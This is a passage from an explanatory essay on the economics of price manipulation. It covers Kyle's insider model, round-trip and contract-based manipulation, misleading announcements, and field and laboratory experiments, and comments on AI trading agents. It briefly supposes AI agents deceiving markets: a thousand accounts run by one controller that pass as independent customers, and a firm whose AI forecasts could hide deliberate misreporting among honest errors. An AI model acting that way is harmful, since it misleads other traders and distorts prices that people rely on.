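The comparison assumes that the informed buyer chooses a policy before learning the state. Once it knows that the good is worthless, it has no reason to spend 2.5 on it, because it has no second-period profit to protect. Not bidding in that state would save it 1.25 on average. But if the other buyer expected this, a price of 0.25 would reveal that the good was valuable, and concealment would fail. The informed buyer therefore has to commit in advance to bidding for the good even when it knows the good is worthless. A trading program with a fixed rule could do this, much as the AI providers in Collina and colleagues' model commit by fixing their models'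 weights. Commitment would matter less if the trader had later profits to protect in both states, for example because a second good was valuable whenever the first was worthless.

Dubey and colleagues' general result about hidden information also relies on threats. In such an equilibrium, a trader follows the plan because deviating would produce an unexpected price, and the others would respond in a way that hurts the trader. Such threats can't work with a continuum of traders, because one trader's deviation doesn't change the price and the others have nothing to respond to.

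### How price-taking becomes reasonable in large markets

Dubey and colleagues warn that the continuum of traders may be "merely a mathematical convenience", of limited use as an approximation to real markets. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied when the approximation is good by measuring how much a consumer could gain by misstating its demand to influence the price. They found that a consumer can generally gain this way, but that the gain shrinks to zero as the number of consumers grows.

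This holds if the economy grows by adding copies of the existing consumers. It also holds for other kinds of growth if the economy approaches one where small changes do not make the equilibrium price jump. Without that condition, even a very small consumer might make the price jump. An AI agent with a small trading share would normally meet these requirements, unless it also held a contract tied to the price, as the seller in the earlier example did.

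Firms that trade repeatedly might also collude by watching for price-cutters and punishing them, as the economist George Stigler described. Green showed in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that such collusion breaks down in markets with many firms, where no firm is visible enough for the others to police, unless "extraordinarily precise information" is available. AI agents that could log and analyse every order might come closer to having that information than human traders do.

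### Small in quantity and small in information

Private information gives a trader a second way to move a price, because other people learn from its trades. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* (McLean, Peck and Postlewaite, 2004) argues that even a trader who controls very little of a good may therefore affect its price.

Their example has two equally likely states and two types of widget. In state one, consumers value a type 1 widget at 25 and a type 2 widget at 0. In state two, they value a type 2 widget at 10 and a type 1 widget at 0. Each producer receives a private signal of the state that is right 80 per cent of the time, then makes one widget. Consumers see how many widgets of each type are on sale, infer what they can about the state, and pay what they expect a widget to be worth.

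Suppose there is one producer and consumers expect it to follow its signal. If the signal points to state two and the producer makes a type 2 widget, consumers think state two has a probability of 0.8 and pay 8. If it makes a type 1 widget instead, consumers conclude that the signal pointed to state one, and they pay 20. The producer would therefore make type 1 widgets whatever its signal, so consumers cannot keep believing that it follows the signal.

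This problem disappears when enough producers have signals of their own. McLean and colleagues cover the cases of one, two and very many producers, and the other figures below come from the same formulas. Each figure is the average price a producer with a signal for state two would get for a type 1 widget if all the others followed their signals. A type 2 widget would bring it 8 on average, whatever the number of producers.

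| Producers | Average price from going against the signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 7.6 |
| Very many | 5.0 |

With seven or more producers, each earns more by following its signal. But this depends on how many producers are informed, not on the size of the market. Suppose only one of a hundred producers receives a signal. The other 99 all make type 1 widgets because they expect those to sell for 12.5 and type 2 widgets to sell for 5. If consumers expected the informed producer to follow its signal, its choice would decide whether every type 1 widget sold for 20 or for 5. After a signal for state two, it would again be choosing between 8 and 20. It makes one per cent of the output but has as much reason to misrepresent its information as a sole producer would.

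McLean and Postlewaite (1999), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, give a formal measure of this kind of influence. They imagine that traders report their signals and that everyone uses the reports to estimate the state. Trader $i$ has the signal $t_i$ but might report $t_i'$, while the others truthfully report $t_{-i}$. The trader's informational size is

$$\nu_i=\max_{t_i,\,t_i'}\ \inf\Big\{\varepsilon>0:\ \Pr\big(\lVert P(\cdot\mid t_{-i},t_i)-P(\cdot\mid t_{-i},t_i')\rVert>\varepsilon\,\big|\,t_i\big)\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

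$P(\cdot\mid t_{-i},t_i)$ lists the probabilities people would assign to the states after those reports, and the double bars measure how far a false report shifts the list. A trader is informationally small if it is unlikely to shift people's beliefs by much.

A trader can be well informed without being informationally large. McLean and Postlewaite give an example with three sellers whose signals are almost always right. Each seller is nearly certain of the state, but a false report from one would hardly ever change the group's estimate, because the other two almost always agree.

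Even in a very large market, one trader can occasionally be decisive. Suppose signals are right 80 per cent of the time, and 500 of 1,001 widget producers have signals for state one and 501 for state two. If one producer switches from state two to state one, the probability of state one rises from 0.2 to 0.8. (McLean and colleagues say it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which would be correct for signals that are right 60 per cent of the time.) But such an even split is extremely unlikely, and a producer has to choose without knowing whether it has happened.

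A well-informed AI agent with a small trading share is therefore informationally small only if others could work out the state without it. If many firms run comparable systems on similar data and decide separately, each system may meet this requirement, however good its forecasts are. An agent with exclusive data, or with an analysis that nobody else can reproduce, fails it even if it trades very little. Its influence then depends on how clearly others can see its trades. Widget buyers can count every widget, but a small order would barely be noticeable in Grossman and Stiglitz's noisy market.

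Prices can fail to reveal what traders know even when there are many traders. The widget market always has another equilibrium, in which every producer ignores its signal and makes type 1. If signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, this happens even with very many producers. A producer with a signal for state two then expects 10 from a type 1 widget and 6 from a type 2, so it prefers to make type 1 despite its signal, even though it cannot influence the price.

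### Auctions with many buyers and sellers

In the widget market, only the producers have private information. *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Reny and Perry, 2006) studies a double auction in which both buyers and sellers have private information and try to influence the price. Each buyer wants one unit and each seller has one. With enough traders and small enough steps between permitted bids, the auction has an equilibrium very close to the fully revealing rational expectations equilibrium, and the traders behave almost like price-takers. This addresses Dubey and colleagues' main complaint, since the bids explain how the information gets into the price.

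The traders must be alike in that their signals all come from the same probability distribution, and the value of the good depends on the state and on a trader's own signal in the same way for everyone. The good also cannot be worth the same to everybody, which rules out an asset that all traders hold purely for its future payout. *Existence of monotone equilibria in large double auctions* (Barelli and Govindan, 2024) gives a shorter proof that needs fewer technical assumptions but still assumes that traders are alike.

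That similarity is essential. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2022), in *Strategic Foundations of Rational Expectations*, showed that an auction can produce the rational expectations outcome only if the differences between types of trader are limited. Without that limit, even a very large auction may not come close. An AI agent with much better signals than everyone else falls outside Reny and Perry's theorem, though one such agent among thousands might do little damage. A market divided between AI traders and people with very different information is a more serious departure from the theorem's assumptions.

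Kovalenkov and Vives (2014), in *Competitive rational expectations equilibria without apology*, compared a financial market of $N$ informed price-takers with one in which the same traders account for their price impact. Both markets also include noise traders, whose orders do not depend on information about the asset's value. If noise trading grows in proportion to $N$, the gap between the two sets of prices shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For any given $N$, the two outcomes are close if the amount of noise trading per informed trader is large relative to the risk that informed traders can bear. Price-taking is therefore a worse approximation for an AI agent with a lot of capital and little aversion to risk, because such an agent would trade more aggressively on what it knows.

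### Informed traders who fool nobody

A large informed trader may be unable to profit from moving a price. In *A Battle of Informed Traders and the Market Game Foundations*, Peck studied a two-period market game with three kinds of trader. "Bulls" own shares and want to sell them at a high price in the second period. "Bears" have sold shares they do not own and want a low price. Both know what the shares are worth, but the third kind, a continuum of ordinary consumers, does not. The bulls buy in the first period, hoping that consumers will read the higher price as good news.

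Suppose four bulls each hold ten shares, and each share is worth 9 dollars. Everyone else offers a total of 90 shares in the first period. Each bull bids 225 dollars, so the price is 900/90, or 10 dollars. Consumers know how much the bulls are inflating the price, so they calculate the true value by adding one bull's ten shares to the 90 and dividing 900 dollars by 100. The second-period price is therefore 9 dollars.

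Each bull has bought 22.5 shares at 10 dollars and now sells 32.5 at 9, which leaves it with 67.50 dollars. If the bulls had just sold their original shares at the true value, each would have received 90. They push up the price only to keep consumers from undervaluing the shares, and no bull can do better by holding back alone. If one bid nothing, total bids would fall to 675 dollars, consumers would conclude that the shares were worth 6.75, and that bull would again end up with 67.50.

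The bears and the consumers gain from the bulls' efforts, because they sell at 10 something worth 9. As the numbers of bulls, bears and consumers grow together, the first-period price approaches the true value and the outcome approaches the rational expectations equilibrium.

Peck's result requires limits on how many shares traders can sell without owning them. Without these limits, bulls and bears would try to outdo each other, and no equilibrium would fully reveal the value of the shares. There would still be an equilibrium in which consumers ignore the first-period price and the informed traders do not try to influence it.

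Consumers must also know what the bulls hold and want. Even an AI agent that did very little of the trading would break this requirement if other traders didn't know that it existed, how many shares it owned or what it was trying to achieve. If consumers underestimated how many shares a bull held, they would correct the price by too little, and the bull could profit by buying more to push the price up.

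The result also holds only if there are no noise traders. Peck considers a version where the consumers' orders are fixed in advance, with too many bids in the first period and too many offers in the second. Bulls and bears then both make money at the consumers' expense. They profit by timing their trades and allowing for their effect on the price, not by misleading anyone, since these consumers draw no conclusions from prices.

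## When it pays to move a price in order to mislead

Peck's consumers can undo the bulls' purchases because no random orders obscure them. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) built the standard model of a large informed trader in a market with noise traders, who place such random orders.

### An insider that holds back but does not bluff

One insider knows an asset's true value $v$ and orders $x$ shares. Noise traders order a random total of $u$ shares. Market makers see only the sum $x + u$, and competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of $v$ given that sum. They know that $v$ is normal with mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and that $u$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$.

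Suppose the market makers use the rule $p = p_0 + \lambda(x+u)$, so that $\lambda$ is the price impact of one share. The insider expects a profit of

$$(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x,$$

which is largest at $x = \beta(v-p_0)$ with $\beta = 1/(2\lambda)$. If the market makers expect the insider to trade this way, their best estimate of $v$ has the slope

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\sigma_v^2}{\beta^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

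Only one pair of values satisfies both conditions:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}.$$

With a prior price of 100 dollars, $\sigma_v = 4$ and $\sigma_u = 1{,}000$ shares, $\beta$ is 250 and $\lambda$ is 0.002. If the true value is 104, the insider buys 1,000 shares, the expected price is 102 and the expected profit is 2,000 dollars. An insider who took the price of 100 as given would want to buy without limit, but any order above 2,000 shares would push the expected price past 104 and lose money on average.

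The insider therefore has market power and uses it, but it always buys on good news and sells on bad. A total order of 1,000 shares might come from the insider, from noise traders or from both, and 102 is the correct estimate given that uncertainty. The noise traders' orders hide the insider's, and the noise traders lose on average exactly what the insider earns.

Dubey and colleagues' informed buyer could gain by committing in advance to hide what it knew. Kyle rules out commitment, arguing that anonymous trading would give the insider a strong incentive to cheat. Committing to a different $\beta$ wouldn't help the insider in his model anyway. The insider's average profit equals the noise traders' average loss, $\lambda\sigma_u^2$, which is largest at $\beta = \sigma_u/\sigma_v$, the value the insider chooses without commitment.

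The price absorbs half of the insider's information, in the sense that the variance of $v$ falls by half once people see the price. This fraction doesn't depend on the amount of noise. If noise traders' orders double in size, the insider doubles its own, the impact per share halves, and the price is as accurate as before. (A risk-averse insider would not expand its trades this much, so extra noise would then make prices less accurate.)

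Kyle also let the insider trade many times in a day. The insider then reveals its information gradually. As trading becomes continuous, the price reaches the true value by the close, and the insider's expected profit becomes twice what it would be with a single round of trading.

### High prices that mislead nobody

Private information can also strengthen ordinary market power. *Strategic Supply Function Competition With Private Information* (Vives, 2011) studies sellers who each submit a schedule of how much they would supply at each price. Each seller has a private, imperfect signal of its own costs, which tend to move with the other sellers' costs.

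When sellers' costs are correlated, a seller can infer from a high price that its rivals have probably had bad news about costs, and that its own costs are probably higher too. It therefore offers less at a high price than it otherwise would. This gives each rival more influence over the price, because other sellers replace less of the output it holds back. When the correlation is high enough, sellers offer *less* at higher prices, and the price rises above the Cournot level. As costs become almost perfectly common to all sellers, the price approaches the collusive level. In the earlier example with two sellers, the Cournot price was 60 and the collusive price was 75.

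These sellers neither coordinate nor deceive, though an observer might take such a price as evidence of collusion or manipulation. Each seller can learn everything relevant that the others know by combining its own signal with the price. AI agents selling services that run on the same rented chips would have costs that move together in this way, so high prices among them would be weak evidence of collusion unless the observer also knew how their costs behaved.

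### Why buying and selling back usually loses money

Now suppose a trader with no information imitates Kyle's insider. It buys 1,000 shares, and the market makers wrongly suspect good news and raise the price to 102. The trader has misled them, but it has paid 102 each for shares worth 100. If it sells them at the next auction and the impact per share is still 0.002, the market makers suspect bad news and lower the price to 100, and the trader loses 2,000 dollars.

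Moving a price deceptively is therefore easy in this market, but profiting from it is hard. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, cite the economist Robert Jarrow for the two usual obstacles. If the truth comes out before the trader sells, the price falls back. If it doesn't, the trader's own sales push the price down as far as its purchases pushed it up.

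Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when these obstacles hold. They define manipulation as a round trip, a series of purchases and sales that add up to zero, with a positive expected profit for someone who has no special information. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it excludes contracts tied to the price. If the lasting impact of a trade follows the same rule at all times, it must be proportional to the size of the trade to rule out such round trips. The temporary impact can take many other forms. The economist Fischer Black had conjectured that uninformed traders could profit in Kyle's market by pretending to be informed. Huberman and Stanzl showed that they cannot, because price impact in that market is proportional to trade size and almost constant over time.

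This protection can fail when liquidity changes. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at 10 dollars, and each share traded moves it by 1 dollar in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. A trader buys 5 shares in each of the first two periods, paying 15 and then 20 dollars a share, and sells all ten at 20 in the third, for a profit of 25 dollars. In Kyle's market, price impact cannot fall like this during the day, because the insider could then earn unlimited profits and there would be no equilibrium. Huberman and Stanzl also cite empirical studies which found that price impact was not proportional to trade size. They conclude that either those estimates were misspecified or traders were passing up profits.

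A patient trader can also make the round trip much cheaper. If it divides the 1,000 shares into $k$ equal lots, buys them one after another and sells them the same way, it pays less than 102 for the early lots and gets more than 100 for the early sales. The loss falls from 2,000 to $2{,}000/k$. The trader still cannot profit from the round trip itself, but with a hundred lots, raising the price to 102 and bringing it back costs only 20 dollars plus fees. Even a small outside gain from having the price at 102 may then exceed this cost.

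### Profiting from other people's orders

Some traders buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. If such feedback traders buy $F$ shares after the manipulator's purchase, they push the price from 102 to $102 + 0.002F$. The manipulator then sells its 1,000 shares at $100 + 0.002F$ and earns

$$1{,}000\,(100 + 0.002F - 102) = 2F - 2{,}000.$$

The round trip is profitable only if $F$ exceeds 1,000, so the feedback traders have to buy more shares than the manipulator did. With $F = 1{,}500$, the price rises from 102 to 105, and the manipulator sells at 103 and earns 1,000 dollars. If the feedback traders, who paid 105, later sell at 100, they lose 7,500 dollars, most of which goes to the market makers rather than the manipulator.

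Trading in lots lowers the threshold. With ten lots, the manipulator needs only a little over 100 shares of follow-on buying, provided that this buying comes after its last purchase and that the feedback traders do not start selling before the manipulator has sold its shares. The second condition is hard to meet, because each of the manipulator's sales lowers the price, and falling prices make feedback traders sell.

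The followers need not be chasing a trend. *Predatory Trading*, by Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2004), considers investors who have to sell, for instance because they have run out of money to support a position. Other traders sell at the same time, which pushes the price too low, and then buy back cheaply. The arithmetic is the same with the signs reversed, so a predator who sells 1,000 shares at 98 and buys them back after a forced sale of 1,500 also earns 1,000 dollars. Predators may even force the sale themselves, if their first sales lower the price enough. *Behavior Based Manipulation* models investors who are more reluctant to sell at a loss than at a gain. A manipulator can exploit this habit by buying up an asset, driving up its price and selling, as long as better-informed traders lack the means to correct the price.

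Manipulation can also work when all traders are rational and maximise expected utility. Allen and Gale (1992) showed that an uninformed speculator can then profit just by buying and selling shares, provided that other investors think the speculator might be informed. That belief isn't enough on its own, because the market makers in Kyle's model hold it too, and manipulation isn't profitable there. The purchase must also move the price more than the later sale does.

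Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, suggest why a purchase can move a price more than a sale does. People without information can usually choose when to buy, and they do best to buy at the same time as each other to avoid trading with insiders. People who need cash have less choice about when to sell. When uninformed buyers stay away, a purchase is therefore more likely than a sale to come from someone with information, so it moves the price more.

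Suppose that buying a 1,000-share lot raises the price by 2 dollars and selling one lowers it by only 1. If the price starts at 100 dollars, a trader who buys one lot at 102 and sells it at 101 loses 1,000 dollars. With three lots the trader breaks even, and with ten it earns 35,000 dollars, because most of the price rise is still there when it begins to sell. A market maker who noticed these profits would change the pricing rule, so the manipulation should work best where market makers are slow to learn or where genuine information makes the asymmetry worth keeping.

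### Profiting from a contract

A trader that holds contracts tied to the price can profit from moving it even if no one follows. Suppose the trader holds $D$ contracts, each of which pays the amount by which the price exceeds 100 at a set time. If it buys 1,000 shares just before then, the price settles at 102 and the contracts pay $2D$ dollars. The trader loses 2,000 dollars when it sells the shares, so the scheme is profitable if $D$ exceeds 1,000.

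That threshold applies to a single purchase of 1,000 shares, and the trader can choose a smaller one. If it buys $q$ shares in one order, its net gain is

$$0.002\,q\,D - 0.002\,q^2 = 0.002\,q\,(D-q),$$

which is largest at $q = D/2$. A trader with only 500 contracts can buy 250 shares, raise the price to 100.50, collect 250 dollars on the contracts and lose 125 on the shares. Apart from fees, then, every contract position gives its holder some reason to move the price. The reason grows quickly with size, because the best attainable gain is proportional to $D^2$.

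The people who lose on the contracts may know that 102 is the wrong price, but they still have to pay because the contracts settle at the market price.

### Misleading announcements

A trader can also move a price by spreading rumours or false reports. Allen and Gale call this information-based manipulation. They distinguish it from trade-based manipulation, which uses only buying and selling, and action-based manipulation, which involves changing the asset's actual value.

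Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, explain how someone with privileged information can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. People would normally stop believing a source that keeps being wrong. But even an honest expert's information is imperfect, so the public cannot be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie or a mistake.

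A simple calculation shows how much honest error helps to hide deliberate misreporting. An asset is worth either 104 or 96, with equal probability, and an analyst gets a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. The public believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the analyst is honest and a 10 per cent chance that it reports the opposite of its signal a quarter of the time.

Suppose the analyst's signal is bad, so that it privately values the asset at 97.60. If it announces good news anyway, the price rises to 102.28, and selling at that price gives it an expected gain of 4.68 per share. Selling at 100 and then telling the truth would give an expected gain of only 2.40. If events contradict the forecast, the public's confidence in the analyst's honesty drops only from 90 to 84 per cent. If signals were perfect, one false forecast would reduce that confidence to zero.

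The example assumes that nobody sees the analyst trade, and regulation could help here. Benabou and Laroque conclude that if people cannot easily verify whether announcements are truthful, limits on trading by insiders may be needed to keep prices informative. The same reasoning would apply to a company that published an AI system's forecasts and also traded on them. Every forecasting system makes mistakes, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which errors were deliberate.

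### Prices that steer real decisions

In all the examples so far, the asset's value is fixed, and the price's eventual return to that value works against the manipulator. Goldstein and Guembel removed this obstacle by letting the price affect the value. In their model, a firm's manager uses the share price to help judge whether a planned investment is good. A speculator, who may or may not have information about the investment, trades twice before the manager decides.

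Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 30 or lose 20, so on average it is worth 5. The speculator has a one-in-two chance of knowing which will happen. If the speculator sells both when it has bad news and when it has no news, evidence of a sale raises the probability of a loss from one half to two thirds. The investment now looks worth about –3.3, so the manager cancels it. When the speculator had no news, the cancellation destroys 5 of expected value. A speculator who sold shares short before the price fell can buy them back at a lower price, and no later news will push the price up again, because the investment never happens.

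The speculator also profits from the first sale because it knows that the shares are overpriced. Their price includes the benefit that the firm expects to get from the market's information, but an uninformed speculator knows that its own trading carries no information.

The scheme fails if the manager would go ahead despite the sale. With a possible gain of 50 instead of 30, the investment still looks worthwhile after the sale. It also looks worthwhile if the speculator has only a one-in-ten chance of being informed, because the manager then learns little from the sale. Goldstein and Guembel find that manipulation requires an investment that is not too attractive initially, a very uncertain outcome, and a firm that expects to learn something useful from its share price. When prices influence the firm very strongly, every equilibrium involves manipulation.

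Buying doesn't work the same way, because an uninformed speculator whose purchases persuade the manager to make a bad investment lowers the value of its own shares. Goldstein and Guembel see this difference as a justification for restricting short sales. Regulators had long been more suspicious of short sales than of purchases, but without a clear theoretical reason. However, the model leaves out side contracts, which could still let a trader gain from pushing a firm to invest.

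This is the most harmful case in the section because the loss is more than a transfer between traders. Like Hayek's tin users, the manager acts sensibly on a signal that is usually informative, and the manipulator depends on that.

### When others expect a manipulator

The strongest argument against worrying about manipulation comes from research on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a model like Kyle's. The manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and the other traders are unsure what the target is. In this model, the average target has no effect on the price, and more uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate.

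To illustrate the first conclusion, suppose everyone knows that the trader holds 2,000 contracts. People expect it to buy shares before settlement and sell them afterwards, so the price moves only if its order differs from what they expect, by 0.002 per share of difference. The trader's best order is halfway between the number of contracts it holds and the number of shares others expect it to buy, so expectations are correct only if it buys 2,000 shares. The price then stays at 100 and the trader gains nothing, but it cannot stop buying without a loss, which is much the position Peck's bulls were in. If it bought no shares, the price would fall to 96 and it would lose 8,000 dollars on its contracts.

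If instead it is equally likely to hold 1,000 or 3,000 contracts, people expect it to buy 2,000 shares on average. With 3,000 contracts it buys 2,500 and lifts the price to 101. With 1,000 it buys 1,500 and the price drops to 99. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post by Hanson, makes the same distinction in general terms, noting that a particular trade may well have moved the price in hindsight, but that the price is unbiased when averaged over everything the manipulator might have wanted.

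The second conclusion is that these errors of plus and minus one dollar may be worth having, because manipulation can give traders a reason to pay for information. To other traders, the manipulator's unpredictable orders are noise, and an informed trader earns more when there is more noise to trade against. In the example of Kyle's market, the insider expects to earn 2,000 dollars. If learning the asset's value costs 3,000 dollars, nobody will pay to learn it, and the price will contain no information. But if a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the standard deviation of uninformed trading, the expected profit rises to 4,000 dollars, someone pays for the information, and the price comes to reflect half of it.

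So a manipulator can finance the research that makes a price accurate. But in this example, the price becomes more accurate only because nobody was informed to begin with. If the information had cost 1,000, the insider would have bought it with or without the manipulator, and accuracy would have been the same. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the effect is more gradual because traders choose how much information to acquire.

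Their result also depends on other traders having roughly the right expectations about the manipulator. Suppose they expect it to hold 2,000 contracts on average when it holds 3,000. It will then buy 2,500 shares each time, and the price will be a dollar too high until they realize their mistake. This could easily happen with AI agents if the other traders mistook a thousand accounts run by one controller for independent customers.

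Informed traders also need enough money to bet against the manipulator. The model assumes that traders are risk-neutral and face no budget limits or trading costs, and that everyone knows how strongly the manipulator wants to reach its target, but not what the target is. Hanson concedes in his blog post that the theory offers no "absolute guarantee". In the laboratory, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could stop a prediction market from producing informative prices.

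Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies a different kind of manipulator, one that doesn't care about losses and only wants to make an event look as likely as possible. The market pays traders using a scoring rule, a formula based on how much they improve the forecast. In equilibrium, the manipulator pretends to have received one of the most favourable signals, and varies which one. A trader who really has such a signal then looks just like the manipulator, so the market has to discount the most valuable information it could receive. Huang and Shoham propose capping how far the price can move at a time.

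Informed traders may have reasons to mislead. Chen, Kash and colleagues analyse prediction markets in which a participant also benefits, outside the market, from moving the price. If this outside benefit is large enough, a participant with bad news may make the same trade as one with good news, so observers can no longer tell the two apart. The market then loses that participant's information, whereas Hanson and Oprea's manipulator adds noise to a market that other people keep informed.

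Even where their result holds, it concerns average accuracy, which matters most to someone who uses many prices. A manager who cancels a good investment because of one manipulated price does not recover the loss when other prices are more accurate.

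## Experiments in which people try to move market prices

Whether a false price lasts depends largely on what other traders believe, which is hard to observe in a real market. Several researchers have therefore traded without any information, or paid other people to distort a price, and compared the result with a similar market or asset that nobody had tampered with. Without this control, it is hard to tell whether a price fell back because traders corrected it or for some other reason.

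### Distortions that faded within a day

At a racetrack, winning bettors share the pool of money bet on the race, so a large bet on a horse lowers the payout per dollar on that horse. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of 500 and 1,000 dollars, cancelled them after about 12 minutes, and compared each horse with a control horse that had similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew in slightly more money from other people, but the net effect was close to zero, could have been chance, and was gone within about 20 minutes.

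The working paper, Camerer (1996), concluded that the net effect was zero because bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. The published version suggests that some bettors had and others had not, and that their reactions cancelled out. If so, the odds held because of the mix of bettors at the track, and a crowd with more followers might have reacted differently.

A manipulator also has trouble passing for an insider at the racetrack, because most money arrives just before the race and someone with a good tip would bet as late as possible to keep the payout high. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, point this out and report an experiment without that drawback. The Iowa Electronic Market, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, had two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election, one paying out on which candidate won the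 most votes and the other on each candidate's share of the vote. One of the two researchers traded on eleven occasions, about ten days apart, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which side to take. The trades came to 3,116 dollars, about 2 per cent of the total volume.

On average, prices moved about 4 per cent in the intended direction within half an hour. Half of the effect was gone after two hours and all of it after twelve. Trades later in the campaign had a larger effect, about 8 per cent, which took a day to disappear. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the people who joined late were less experienced.

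On seven occasions the researcher traded in only one of the markets and used the other as the control. Anyone who thought the trades reflected real news about a candidate should have expected both prices to change, but the control price hardly moved. On the other four occasions the researcher traded in both markets, and the effect lasted about a day. That estimate is imprecise, but the effect should last longer when both prices move together.

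Rhode and Strumpf also looked at suspected manipulation by others, where they had no control group. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales on the TradeSports exchange drove the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling ended, the price was back within its normal range. A smaller fall in September took about 45 minutes to reverse. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper allegations of outright manipulation in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, though nobody knows how many were true. Prices in presidential races typically returned to their earlier range within days, but there were signs of longer effects in state and city races.

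The October trader spent about $20,000 and got coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Readers of that coverage may never have looked at the corrected price.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers know the true value of the asset and decide who else knows it. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders an extra payment that depended on the median price. Veiga and Vorsatz recount in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (2008) that these traders bid more, but the others offset their bids and the price stayed as accurate as before. This fits Hanson and Oprea's later theory about manipulators whom other traders expect. However, Deck, Lin and Porter found that well-funded manipulators did make prices uninformative.

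Veiga and Vorsatz (2009), in *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market*, used a robot as the manipulator. Twelve people traded an asset whose value was either high or low, and only three of them knew which. The robot bought ten shares early in each round and sold them later, whatever the value. When the value was low, the robot raised the last price of the round, because some uninformed traders took its purchases as a sign of high value and bought too. When the value was high, the price came to reflect what the informed traders knew with or without the robot. The robot lost money on average.

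Their follow-up used 432 students in 36 sessions. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 units of laboratory money. In some sessions, four people knew the exact value. In others, six or all twelve people knew one of the two values the asset did not have. Half of the sessions in each group included the robot. Students in those sessions knew that an uninformed robot was trading, but not how it traded.

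The robot had a detectable effect on prices in only one case, when the asset was worth 125 and four people knew it. In that case, the average price was 303 with the robot and 234 without it. By the last trade the prices were 237 and 213, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on the average price is weak evidence on its own, because Veiga and Vorsatz made nine such comparisons, and if the robot had no effect, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one result this strong. The effect is more credible because the first study also found one in the same situation.

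The effect may have been weaker in the second study because the informed traders had more shares to sell. Nobody could sell shares they did not own. In the first study, each person started with two shares, so the three informed traders had six between them to sell, while the robot bought ten. In the second, the four informed traders started with four shares each, or sixteen in total. Veiga and Vorsatz also point to the larger number of shares and of informed traders.

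They also found that the robot earned more than the average trader, and concluded that such manipulation is individually rational. But the robot began each round with four shares and sold those as well, in a market where prices were usually too high. The table compares its earnings with what four shares would have sold for at the average price in the sessions without a robot. The last column is a separate calculation based on their published averages.

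| Who had information | Robot's earnings per round | Earnings from not trading | Four shares sold at the no-robot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, partly informed | 1,465 | 1,367 | 1,489 |
| Twelve people, partly informed | 1,502 | 1,367 | 1,525 |
| Four people, fully informed | 1,391 | 1,367 | 1,460 |

In all three cases, only selling the four shares would have earned slightly more. The robot's profit therefore seems to have come from selling an overpriced asset. Buying and reselling ten more shares probably lost money, as the theory of round trips predicts.

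Some traders earned far less with the robot present, even where it had no visible effect on the price. When all twelve traders were partly informed and the asset was worth 125, those who knew only that it was not worth 375 had to guess between 125 and 525. They earned 339 per round without the robot and 5 with it, which suggests that they took its purchases as a sign of the higher value.

The researchers in these studies assigned the manipulation, but people also try to manipulate prices unprompted. *Asset market manipulation*, a later chapter on the racetrack experiment, cites laboratory markets in which informed participants traded against their own information to lure others into following them.

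### Small trades that lasted for months

The largest experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), had a different result. It covered 817 markets, each with at least ten traders, on Manifold, a website where users bet on questions about politics, technology and sport. For each market, Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to trade the probability up by five points, trade it down by five points or not trade.

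The trades initially moved prices in the two groups of manipulated markets ten points further apart. This effect shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days (standard error 1.4). Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random which markets to push up and which to push down, so they can attribute the effect to their own trades.

Users could donate Manifold's original currency to charity but could not exchange it for cash. When the site introduced markets in a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, pushing prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved back only part of the way, and the markets pushed up stayed higher on each of the six days with full data. Prices may have moved back faster than in the original markets, but the sample was too small to be sure.

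Bots looking for mispriced questions already made up a large part of Manifold's trade, but they did not remove the effect. Bots can also push prices themselves. In *An Experimental Study of Cryptocurrency Market Dynamics* (2018), the researchers' bots made hundreds of thousands of tiny random trades in 217 cryptocurrency markets over six months. Comparison with control trials showed that other traders were susceptible to peer influence.

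### Why some prices recovered and others did not

Part of the difference may be due to the small number of trades in Iowa. Eleven trades could reveal a large effect over a few hours but not a small one that lasted a week. If Iowa prices had varied over a week as much as Manifold prices did, the average of eleven trades would have had a standard error of about 1.6 points. The trades initially moved the winner contract by only 2.5 cents on the dollar, so even if most of that change had persisted, it would have been hard to detect.

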